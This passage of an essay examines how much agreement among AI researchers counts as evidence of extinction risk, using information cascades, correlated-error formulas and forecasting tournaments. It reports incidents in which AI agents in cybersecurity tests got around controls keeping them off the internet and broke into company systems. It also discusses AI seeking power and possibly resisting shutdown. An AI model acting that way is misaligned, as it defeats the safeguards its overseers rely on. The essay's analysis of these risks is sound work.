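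According to the Coefficient Giving grantmaker, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023 than do now, and newcomers today more often meet the subject directly. A new survey might therefore find a wider range of influences than Clarke and McCaffary did.

### Hinton, Bengio and the 2023 statement

Unlike students who picked up their worries from a club, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of deep learning, had been eminent for decades before they became publicly alarmed about AI.

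In an early 2023 interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, Hinton said that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but he now thought it might be 20 years or less. A few years earlier he would have said "no way" to five years, but he no longer ruled it out completely.

Hinton has also given a reason for thinking such systems would be dangerous. In remarks that MIT Sloan reported, he said that sooner or later someone will give AI the ability to create its own subgoals. He thinks it will quickly realise that getting more control is a good subgoal, which is the idea of instrumental convergence. The argument is open to Thorstad's objection about the bank, but it clearly doesn't appeal to someone else's authority.

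Bengio's account is similar. He had known about the concerns for years but thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about until he tried ChatGPT. He has since said that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work might be harmful.

The new evidence that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds was about the speed of progress. The argument about control had been in print for years, and neither man needed a better version of it to take the danger seriously. Their reversals are strong evidence that AI progress surprised people who knew the technology extremely well. They are weaker evidence that capable systems will seek power, since LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, saw the same progress and remained unworried.

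Hinton is also unusually clear about how other people's opinions affect his estimate. In 2024 he said that he thought the risk was above 50% but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. After taking account of the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at 10% to 20%. The first figure is close to an independent impression, and the second is an all-things-considered belief. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate. If Omar hears that figure and lowers it to allow for the sceptics, he may be counting them twice, because Hinton had probably already allowed for them.

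In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which included hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement contained no probability and no account of how AI might cause extinction. Someone who thought the chance was 1% could sign it as comfortably as someone who thought it was 50%. People could also sign it whether they had studied the question for years or simply trusted Hinton. The statement showed that concern had spread well beyond the forums, and it gave outsiders a reason to look at the arguments. But readers who became worried because of the signatures alone were deferring, and they could not know how many of the signatories had done the same.

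### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had over 115 million views by the next day.

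Much of what Coxon wrote was about people and companies. Stanciuc (2026) summarises his case in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He wrote less about why he feared the technology itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes his warning about "superhuman systems that can hack anything", which he said could also acquire real power and resources.

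Other researchers soon joined in, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several of their posts. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) reported a longer thread by Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic. Christiano's warning appears in Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Later that month, Nanda gave an estimate in one of the videos covered in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The table sorts the passages these outlets quoted or reported.

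| Person | Reason for thinking AI dangerous | Probability | What they said about other people, or their own sincerity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | Self-improving systems will be able to hack anything and gain power | None | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | The company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Over 10% within ten years | "We really do earnestly believe" it |
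| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Developers can only nudge AI towards better behaviour; models have hacked real companies unasked | None | More senior employees are more concerned |
| Anna Wang, Anthropic | No viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI | None | Her peers commonly feel the same |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | At the current pace, avoiding all the bad outcomes would take luck | Doesn't know | None |
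| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | None | None | He would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | None | None | Many researchers think they may be building something that could kill everyone |
| Paul Christiano | None | "Meaningful risk" of losing control very soon | None |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | None | At least 10% | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | None | 10% is reasonable | None |

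Five of the ten gave some reason. The most common was that nobody knows how to align a system much more capable than people, which Hubinger, Marks and Wang each said in some form. That supports one step of the argument, but in the quoted passages nobody explains why a badly aligned system would try to take control, which is the step Thorstad attacks. Marks came closest, because he pointed to things AI systems had done, which a reader can look up without trusting him.

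The sorting applies to the statements, not to the people who made them. Hubinger has published technical work on how AI systems could acquire goals their developers never intended, and Nanda wrote a talk on how to form one's own views. A post on X has little room for any of that. Hubinger's post had about 40 million views within two days, and very few of its readers will go on to read his papers, so most of them could only take his number on trust.

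Hubinger's figure is considerably more pessimistic than the 10% that AI researchers gave in ESPAI when asked about losing control of AI, although Nolan calls the two close. Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, while the survey question had no deadline.

The link Marks describes between seniority and worry about AI risk could be a selection effect. Anthropic's founders set up the company largely out of concern about safety, and the people who joined early, many of whom will be senior by now, were likely to share that concern. The fact that the people who know most are the most worried may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that others should worry more. In ESPAI, the most-cited researchers were no more worried than the rest.

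The warnings weren't entirely independent. Hubinger, Wang and Turner were responding to Coxon, and Wolfe was responding to Hubinger. People who disagreed had less reason to speak up, and Zeteo was looking for alarmed experts. Even so, Coxon's resignation seems mainly to have prompted these researchers to say in public what they already thought. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for ways to slow the automation of AI development. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes a post that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote only hours before Coxon's. Clark said he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure.

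### Sincerity and where the worry came from

Several of these researchers tried hard to show that they were sincere. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This answers the suspicion that the warnings were marketing, at least in his case, but it doesn't make the danger more likely to be real, because people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

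In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026), who has long worked on building AGI himself, objects to the popular account of Coxon as a programmer who became alarmed by what he saw at work. He writes that Coxon had links to the effective altruism movement before he joined either company, including a 2022 scholarship from a foundation that funds much of the movement. He acknowledges that the records of individual awards no longer seem to be public. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere, but describes the publicity as part of an organised campaign.

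If Goertzel is right about the order of events, Coxon resembles the imaginary student in Ahmed and colleagues' study, and his years at OpenAI and Anthropic would be poor evidence that working on advanced AI makes people worry about it. But this would not weaken his reasons or his report of what his colleagues say in private, part of which two people still at Anthropic publicly confirmed. An early affiliation is not enough to support Goertzel's claim about a coordinated campaign.

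In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) replies to the broader charge that money explains the concern about AI risk. He agrees that well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and that they deserve scepticism. But he argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the accusation because they want AI to stay unregulated. Since there is money on both sides, Omar can't work out whom to believe by following it.

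### The same incidents, read differently

Coxon told *Wired* that he spoke out partly because of an incident in July 2026. OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall asked security specialists about such cases. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said that they had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. He wouldn't predict the future, and he readily admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work.

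Anthropic's own interpretation changed as it investigated similar break-ins by its Claude models. In July it called three of them failures of operations more than of alignment, since staff had mistakenly left the test systems connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth, it emphasized the models' biased reasoning and recklessness more. The two explanations are compatible, since human mistakes made the break-ins possible and the models chose to carry them out.

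Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doesn't expect language models to cause extinction, gives a fuller account of the incidents in which agents broke into other systems than most of the worried posts. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* explains that an agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. The agents in the incidents belonged to a narrow type that had hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails and few limits on their actions, and ran for long periods without supervision. Newport contrasts them with coding agents, because OpenAI had scanned tens of millions of coding agent records and found no high-severity incidents. His solution is to stop making the narrow type more powerful.

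Newport says much less about why such agents couldn't become superintelligent. He says that their abilities are more uneven and limited than press releases suggest, and that many computer scientists outside Silicon Valley agree with him. The first point is a reason, though a weak one after a year of very rapid progress. With the second, he asks for the reader's trust, just as Wang did when she mentioned her peers. He also guesses that the companies pursue these agents because of a quasi-religious belief in technological salvation. Even if he is right about their motives, that doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

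Better security would prevent some break-ins whether Newport or Coxon is right about where AI is heading. It is more useful to measure how often agents attempt unrequested break-ins, and whether they do so less often as developers improve the agents' training. Omar could follow those results himself without needing to know which forums the researchers had read as students.

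## How much does agreement among researchers prove?

Suppose Omar gives a 5% chance to the claim that highly capable AI agents will resist being switched off. Five researchers then tell him it is true. Each is three times as likely to say so if the claim is true as if it is false. If they reached this view independently, each report triples his odds, which start at 1 to 19 and end at 243 to 19, a probability of about 93%. If all five are repeating what they heard from the same person, his odds should triple only once, to 3 to 19, or about 14%.

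When experts agree on a probability, the strength of their combined evidence depends on how much of it they share. Suppose five people start at 5%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Someone who combined all five pieces would reach about 69%. If all five people had read the same report, the combined estimate would still be 10%. Similarly, if five researchers each dropped from 5% to 1% for independent reasons, combining those reasons would lower the estimate to about 1 in 73,000. Most AI researchers read overlapping papers and know about the same experiments, so their situation is probably much closer to that of the five people who read the same report.

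### Counting independent sources

Most groups of experts fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. A standard formula converts *n* experts into an effective number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
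| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and a million would provide hardly any more. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for experts who give probabilities, so we can apply it to Omar. At the same correlation, his five researchers should raise his estimate from 5% to about 39%. A hundred would raise it to 65%, and no number could raise it past 67%.

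Correlated errors, rather than correlated opinions, make agreement weaker evidence. Astronomers all agree about the next eclipse because they are all right, and that doesn't make them less independent. But the forecasters in Epoch AI's review all started from the same outdated revenue figure, so asking another thousand people the same question wouldn't have helped.

The formula assumes that the experts are about equally reliable and that we weight them equally. Equal weighting works poorly when experts fall into camps. If 90 researchers repeat one report and 10 repeat another, the formula gives an effective number of 1.2, because the larger camp dominates the average. Someone who knew about the camps could weight the two reports equally and have two sources. Clarke and McCaffary's clusters allow this kind of correction for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

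The formula also describes averages, and it can be badly wrong about majority votes. Suppose three people are each right 60% of the time. On 40% of questions all three are right, and on the other 60% exactly one is. The formula counts them as 2.25 independent sources, but their majority is right only 40% of the time, so asking any one of them would be better. The example is contrived, but philosophers take the possibility seriously. According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, they had debated whether dependence can make a group less competent than its members but had not estimated the size of the effect.

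Nobody has measured ρ for AI researchers' views on catastrophe, which would require knowing which of their answers were wrong. Researchers can measure it for AI systems that judge other systems' answers, because the test questions have an answer key. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten such judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three of the best judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had a correlation of 0.56 and were together worth only 1.4. Among the strongest models, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

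People aren't language models, so these numbers don't carry over to researchers. But they are a reason not to assume that experts' mistakes are independent just because the experts are very good or work for rival organisations. Even a modest correlation makes it much more common for everyone to be wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, they are unanimously wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the simulation, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5, about once in 66.

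### How a group can copy its way to a wrong answer

Errors can become correlated even when everyone starts with their own evidence. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and set aside their own evidence, so further agreement adds no information.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable, but 99 of the 100 favour B. The one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person has a tip for B, but it only cancels out the first person's tip, so she goes by the slight odds in favour of A and chooses A too. The third person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have chosen A with either tip. He is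 therefore in the same position she was and also chooses A, as does everyone after him. All 100 people end up in A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculate how often this happens. Suppose researchers consider a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each investigates privately and gets evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. They announce their verdicts one after another, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

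1. The first researcher says what her evidence suggests.
2. If the second researcher's evidence agrees with her verdict, he repeats it. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two verdicts differ, the third researcher can ignore both and is in the same position as the first. But suppose both were "true". Together they make the claim about 75% likely. If the third researcher's own evidence says "false", that lowers the figure only to 57%, so she says "true" anyway.
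4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have said "true" whatever she had found. He has learned nothing from her and faces the same choice, so he says "true" as well, and so does everyone after him.

If the claim is true, the first two researchers both say so with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%. Both say "false" with probability 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. In the other 21% of groups, the two disagree and the process starts again with the next pair. In the long run, about 75% of groups settle on the right answer and 25% on the wrong one.

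A thousand researchers who agree after such a process are therefore right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for any one of them alone. The majority of seven researchers who formed their views without hearing one another's would be right 87% of the time. If the thousand had pooled their evidence, they would almost certainly have been right.

Cascades start even sooner when the best-informed person speaks first. If the first researcher's evidence is slightly better than anyone else's, the second researcher sets their own aside, and the whole group relies on one person's findings. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits this effect. The 2023 statement on extinction risk instead listed two senior researchers, Hinton and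 Bengio, first.

The people in the model know how little their agreement means, but an outsider may not. Someone who hears ten verdicts of "true" and treats each as separate evidence will be 99.98% sure of the claim when they should be only 75% sure. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes models in which people make this mistake about their own group. They grow more certain as the number of followers rises, and can become certain of the wrong answer.

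### Do cascades happen with AI risk?

A cascade should produce near-unanimity, and the wide spread of ESPAI's answers suggests that AI researchers as a whole are far from it. Smaller groups could still be in cascades and could settle on different answers. The 2021 review cites an experiment with several separate online music markets, in which people could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. A song's popularity in one market barely predicted its popularity in another. Likewise, a circle of safety researchers and a company laboratory might have started with similar evidence and ended up with very different levels of worry, depending on who spoke first in each.

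Researchers can give probabilities, which helps groups reach the truth. In the basic model, someone who is barely convinced gives the same answer as someone who is sure. If people can answer with any number, their answers reflect small differences in evidence, and groups generally converge on the truth. When evidence is right 70% of the time, even going from three possible answers to five cuts the typical distance between the group's final answer and the truth from 50 percentage points to under 20.

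But a few options can be worse than two. When the choices are 0%, 50% and 100%, and people want to avoid large errors, the first person says 50% whatever her evidence. Nobody learns anything from her answer, so everyone else says 50% too. If the evidence is only slightly better than a coin toss, people do no better with 49 options than with three. Evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe may well be that weak. Many researchers also stick to round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and some of the most visible acts, such as signing a statement or resigning from a company, are yes-or-no choices.

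Publishing reasons also helps, but may not be enough to stop wrong cascades. They wouldn't last if everyone could see all of the evidence. But Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a version of the model in which each person sees the evidence of only the person immediately before them, and wrong cascades still form and can last forever. The same happens if people can ask a predecessor for the full reasoning but asking takes even a little effort, because eventually the previous verdict looks reliable enough that asking doesn't seem worthwhile. Carlsmith published his reasoning at length, but reading it takes days, so it is tempting to just repeat his number. The same temptation arises when a famous researcher gives a sceptical talk.

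New public evidence can correct a group's wrong answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 1992 paper considers people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. Without any public evidence, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. One public finding per thousand people, no more reliable than anybody's private evidence, raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98. Public findings about AI are far more frequent, and include benchmark results and reports of agents breaking into other systems. Most concern what AI can do and some concern how it behaves, so a cascade about either is unlikely to last long. Very few bear directly on whether people would permanently lose control, so a mistaken consensus about that could persist despite a great deal of news.

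Intelligence and numbers offer no protection. Everyone in the model reasons perfectly, and the group can be as large as one likes.

### When agreement between dependent people counts

A view learned from someone else can still deserve some weight. The philosopher Adam Elga calls it "completely uncontroversial" that an extra opinion matters only to the extent that it is independent of the opinions already counted. Lackey disputes this. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett sets out Lackey's argument with the story of a student who is stuck on a logic exam and looks at three classmates' answers. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the other. All three are equally good at logic, but Chad copied Beth.

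Lackey replies that it matters how Chad copied. If he checked Beth's working for mistakes, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence for the student, even though he got the answer from her. If he would have copied anything, his answer is worthless as evidence. Lackey thinks Chad's irrationality can explain this without any general rule against dependent opinions.

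Barnett accepts what she says about careful copying but thinks we still need the rule. In Barnett's example, there are two methods of telling a chick's sex, each right 90% of the time and impossible to misapply. One person uses the first method and says that a chick is female, while millions use the second and say that it is male. None of the millions is irrational, and they may never have met. But an onlooker should still think the two answers equally likely, because anyone who knew what one of the millions had said could have predicted what the rest would say.

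Barnett's test is therefore whether we could have predicted the agreement. If Beth is right five times in six, her answer alone deserves 83% confidence. Chad's agreement adds nothing if he copies her blindly. If he is equally reliable and works independently, his agreement raises the figure to 96%. If he copies her but would have caught half of her mistakes, and never rejects a correct answer, the figure rises to 91%. Lackey is right that dependent agreement can count, and we can use Barnett's test to judge how much. The two disagree mainly about whether Chad's opinion is still dependent when he might have rejected Beth's answer.

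Goldman's point about gurus and their followers also applies to arguments about AI risk. Suppose one reader of Carlsmith's report would accept it 90% of the time if it were sound and 30% if it weren't. Her agreement triples the odds that it is sound. Another reader, who joined a safety fellowship because he was already worried, would accept it 90% of the time if it were sound and 80% if it weren't, so his agreement barely changes the odds. Likewise, an engineer's agreement with a sceptical lecture is weak evidence if she would probably have agreed anyway because everyone in her laboratory admires it.

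The chick example applies even to people who think for themselves. Ruth and a researcher in another country could each spend weeks on Carlsmith's six premises, never discuss them and both arrive at 10%. They would have independent impressions, but if the argument contains a mistake that most careful readers miss, both will probably miss it, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two people who used different methods. Understanding an argument makes a person better at finding its flaws, but it doesn't make their errors independent of everyone else's.

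Agreement can also be stronger evidence than agreement between two independent people. Barnett points out that people with complementary skills may almost never make the same mistake, so they are very likely to be right when they agree. Tarsney and Thorstad approached instrumental convergence from opposite sides, so their shared doubts about how much it predicts deserve more weight than agreement between two philosophers who had set out to defend the same side.

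### Can researchers communicate too much?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found in computer simulations that more communication can make a research community less reliable. This can happen even when scientists share their actual results, which would seem to prevent cascades, since they depend on hidden evidence.

In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods, such as two treatments for a disease, without knowing which works better. Each uses the method that currently looks better and updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. When everyone hears from everyone, the group agrees fastest but chooses the worse method more often than when each scientist hears from only a couple of neighbours. A few unlucky early results could lead the whole group to abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. In a loosely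 connected group, the unlucky results spread slowly enough that some scientists keep using the better method.

His example is the stomach ulcer. A large study in the 1950s failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. It took about three decades for others to show that it was right.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later varied the simulation and found that limited communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, their studies are small and the methods differ little. On easier problems, the well-connected groups were about as reliable and much faster.

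Parts of AI risk research look like Zollman's hard case. For years most academics considered the subject fringe, so few of them ran experiments that might have shown otherwise. A community that takes power-seeking for granted could make the opposite mistake, because its researchers may see little point in testing whether ordinary training already prevents it. A loosely connected field is more reliable but learns more slowly. If Hubinger is right that there is a substantial chance of catastrophe within ten years, the harm from the delay could outweigh the benefit of the added reliability.

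There are easier ways to get some of the benefit. Banerjee shows that a group can do better if the first few people to choose can't see what anyone else has chosen. The organisers of a workshop on AI risk could ask everyone for an estimate and their main reasons before the first talk, and keep the answers hidden until everyone has replied. The participants could then talk freely, and there would still be a record of what they thought before they heard each other.

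## What happens when people argue about AI risk at length?

If worried and unworried people disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's reasons, a long argument should bring their estimates closer together. Ruth might find that a step in her argument that she took for granted is doubtful, or a sceptic might find that Ruth has a good answer to an objection he thought was fatal. Brief exposure to the arguments is a poor test of this. Field's short readings barely changed anyone's views, but the sample was too small to detect a moderate effect. Two earlier projects gave people months to argue.

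### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest, held from June to October 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast and discussed threats to humanity in four stages. The organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written reasoning that made other people's predictions more accurate, so participants had a motive to share their best arguments.

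*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of debate. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, which also covers disasters short of extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more pessimistic about other threats, including nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the gap was much larger for AI.

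Some readers thought the tournament was a poor test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the "AI experts", had hardly seen the arguments before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, might not be enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype, and that he wasn't ready to explain to them why he disagreed.

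### Eight weeks with the other side

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a smaller project in April and May 2023, partly to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The organisers chose eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The organisers also chose eleven concerned participants, a mixture of safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and expected each of them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first candidates. Several of the concerned group had good forecasting records. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed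 strongly, the results don't show how a typical AI researcher would respond to eight weeks of argument.

Sceptical and concerned participants debated on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, they each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also read Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent readings or sessions presenting the sceptical case to the concerned group. The project was therefore a better test of whether arguments for concern persuade sceptics than of whether counterarguments reassure people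 who are already worried.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. This definition excludes a future in which billions of people survive but AI systems permanently hold all the power, though ESPAI's wording would probably include it.

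The median sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points. But the concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end, so the gap shrank by only 8% in log odds.

Even this overstates what the arguments achieved. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, shortly after GPT-4 came out. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in the field had signed a public statement about the risk. A fourth did so after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people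 survive, which most people wouldn't count as becoming less worried. The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, the organisers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could describe the other's case much as that group would have. For example, a sceptic whom the researchers call Blake listed, as one of the concerned group's best arguments, that the sceptics had given no convincing reason why instrumental convergence shouldn't be a concern. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

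The lists mostly match. The sceptics' own arguments fall under six headings, while the concerned group's account of them has four. It leaves out the claims that there is too little evidence that AIs will want to harm people and that 2100 is too soon. Some concerned participants did touch on these points. One thought the sceptics' most helpful argument was that fitting AI into the economy would take a long time. But Rosenberg and colleagues think timing and AIs' goals did most to divide the groups. The sceptics reproduced nearly everything on the concerned group's list, but left out the idea that survival would require many things to go right.

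Stating an opponent's argument is also one of the easier abilities in Hills's account of understanding. Participants did not have to apply the other side's reasoning to a new case, such as whether the flight-booking assistant would resist shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. Still, 80 hours made almost no difference to the median sceptic, and that is far more time than most AI researchers will ever spend on the question.

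### What might have changed their minds

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might shift people's estimates, nearly all of which they could check by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each, participants said how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

The best question for reducing the disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, the median pair on this question.

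| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe estimate now | If METR finds it | If METR doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake are now 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR reports these abilities, the gap will grow to about 30 points, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it doesn't, the gap will shrink to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of such a report, which gives an expected gap of a little under 22 points. The answer to the best question would therefore remove about 5% of the disagreement on average, mainly by reassuring Yael if METR doesn't report the abilities.

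This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because it is partly arithmetic. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%, whatever evidence is on the way. Anyone who is very confident will expect to stay confident, so the small share of the disagreement explained by near-term questions isn't a sign that the sceptics were stubborn. The median sceptic would have gone up tenfold, to 1%, if METR had found the dangerous abilities. Better questions may also exist, and people could learn only a limited amount about the rest of the century from seven years of evidence.

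Another reason for caution is that people aren't very good at predicting how they will react. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new AI policies to affect their estimates much, but several of them then changed their estimates because of policy news. They also estimated twice how likely an existential catastrophe would be after two incidents in which AIs kill large and growing numbers of people. Their median estimate was 37% when they had about ten minutes to think, but 17% when they had about an hour, which was lower than their estimate if the incidents never happened. Individual answers the second time ranged from 6% to 90%. Asking people what would change their minds is a useful test of understanding, but the answer can apparently depend on how long they have to think.

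Another question was whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The median sceptic gave this 5% and the median concerned participant 30%. The later break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models involved hacking of roughly this kind, though to count, the developers would also have to try to disable the system in response. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

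### Whose change of mind would count

Two of the questions were about other people's opinions. One asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Nanda, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would have lowered their own estimate to 6%. Only one event on the list, a widely accepted solution to the alignment problem, would have lowered it further. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their estimates in response to the researchers' change of opinion.

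The sceptics had their own authorities. The most informative question for the median sceptic was whether superforecasters would become more concerned about AI risk. This question was much less informative for the concerned group.

This is partly deference, but Rosenberg and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation that seems right for most of the participants. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would convince you too. Their change of mind is higher-order evidence, which you can use without planning to copy them. Gus, a sceptic, gave a reasonable explanation for why the alignment researchers wouldn't move him. They thought so differently from him that if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later. It would depend on why they had changed their minds.

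But the two groups disagreed about whose reasoning was sound, and eight weeks of conversation hadn't resolved that. Track records don't resolve it either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-run questions.

### Agreement over a thousand years

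The groups' answers to some questions were much closer than their headline estimates. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI (extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe fall in average well-being) over a much longer period.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
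| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of the bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| At least one between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| At least one between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

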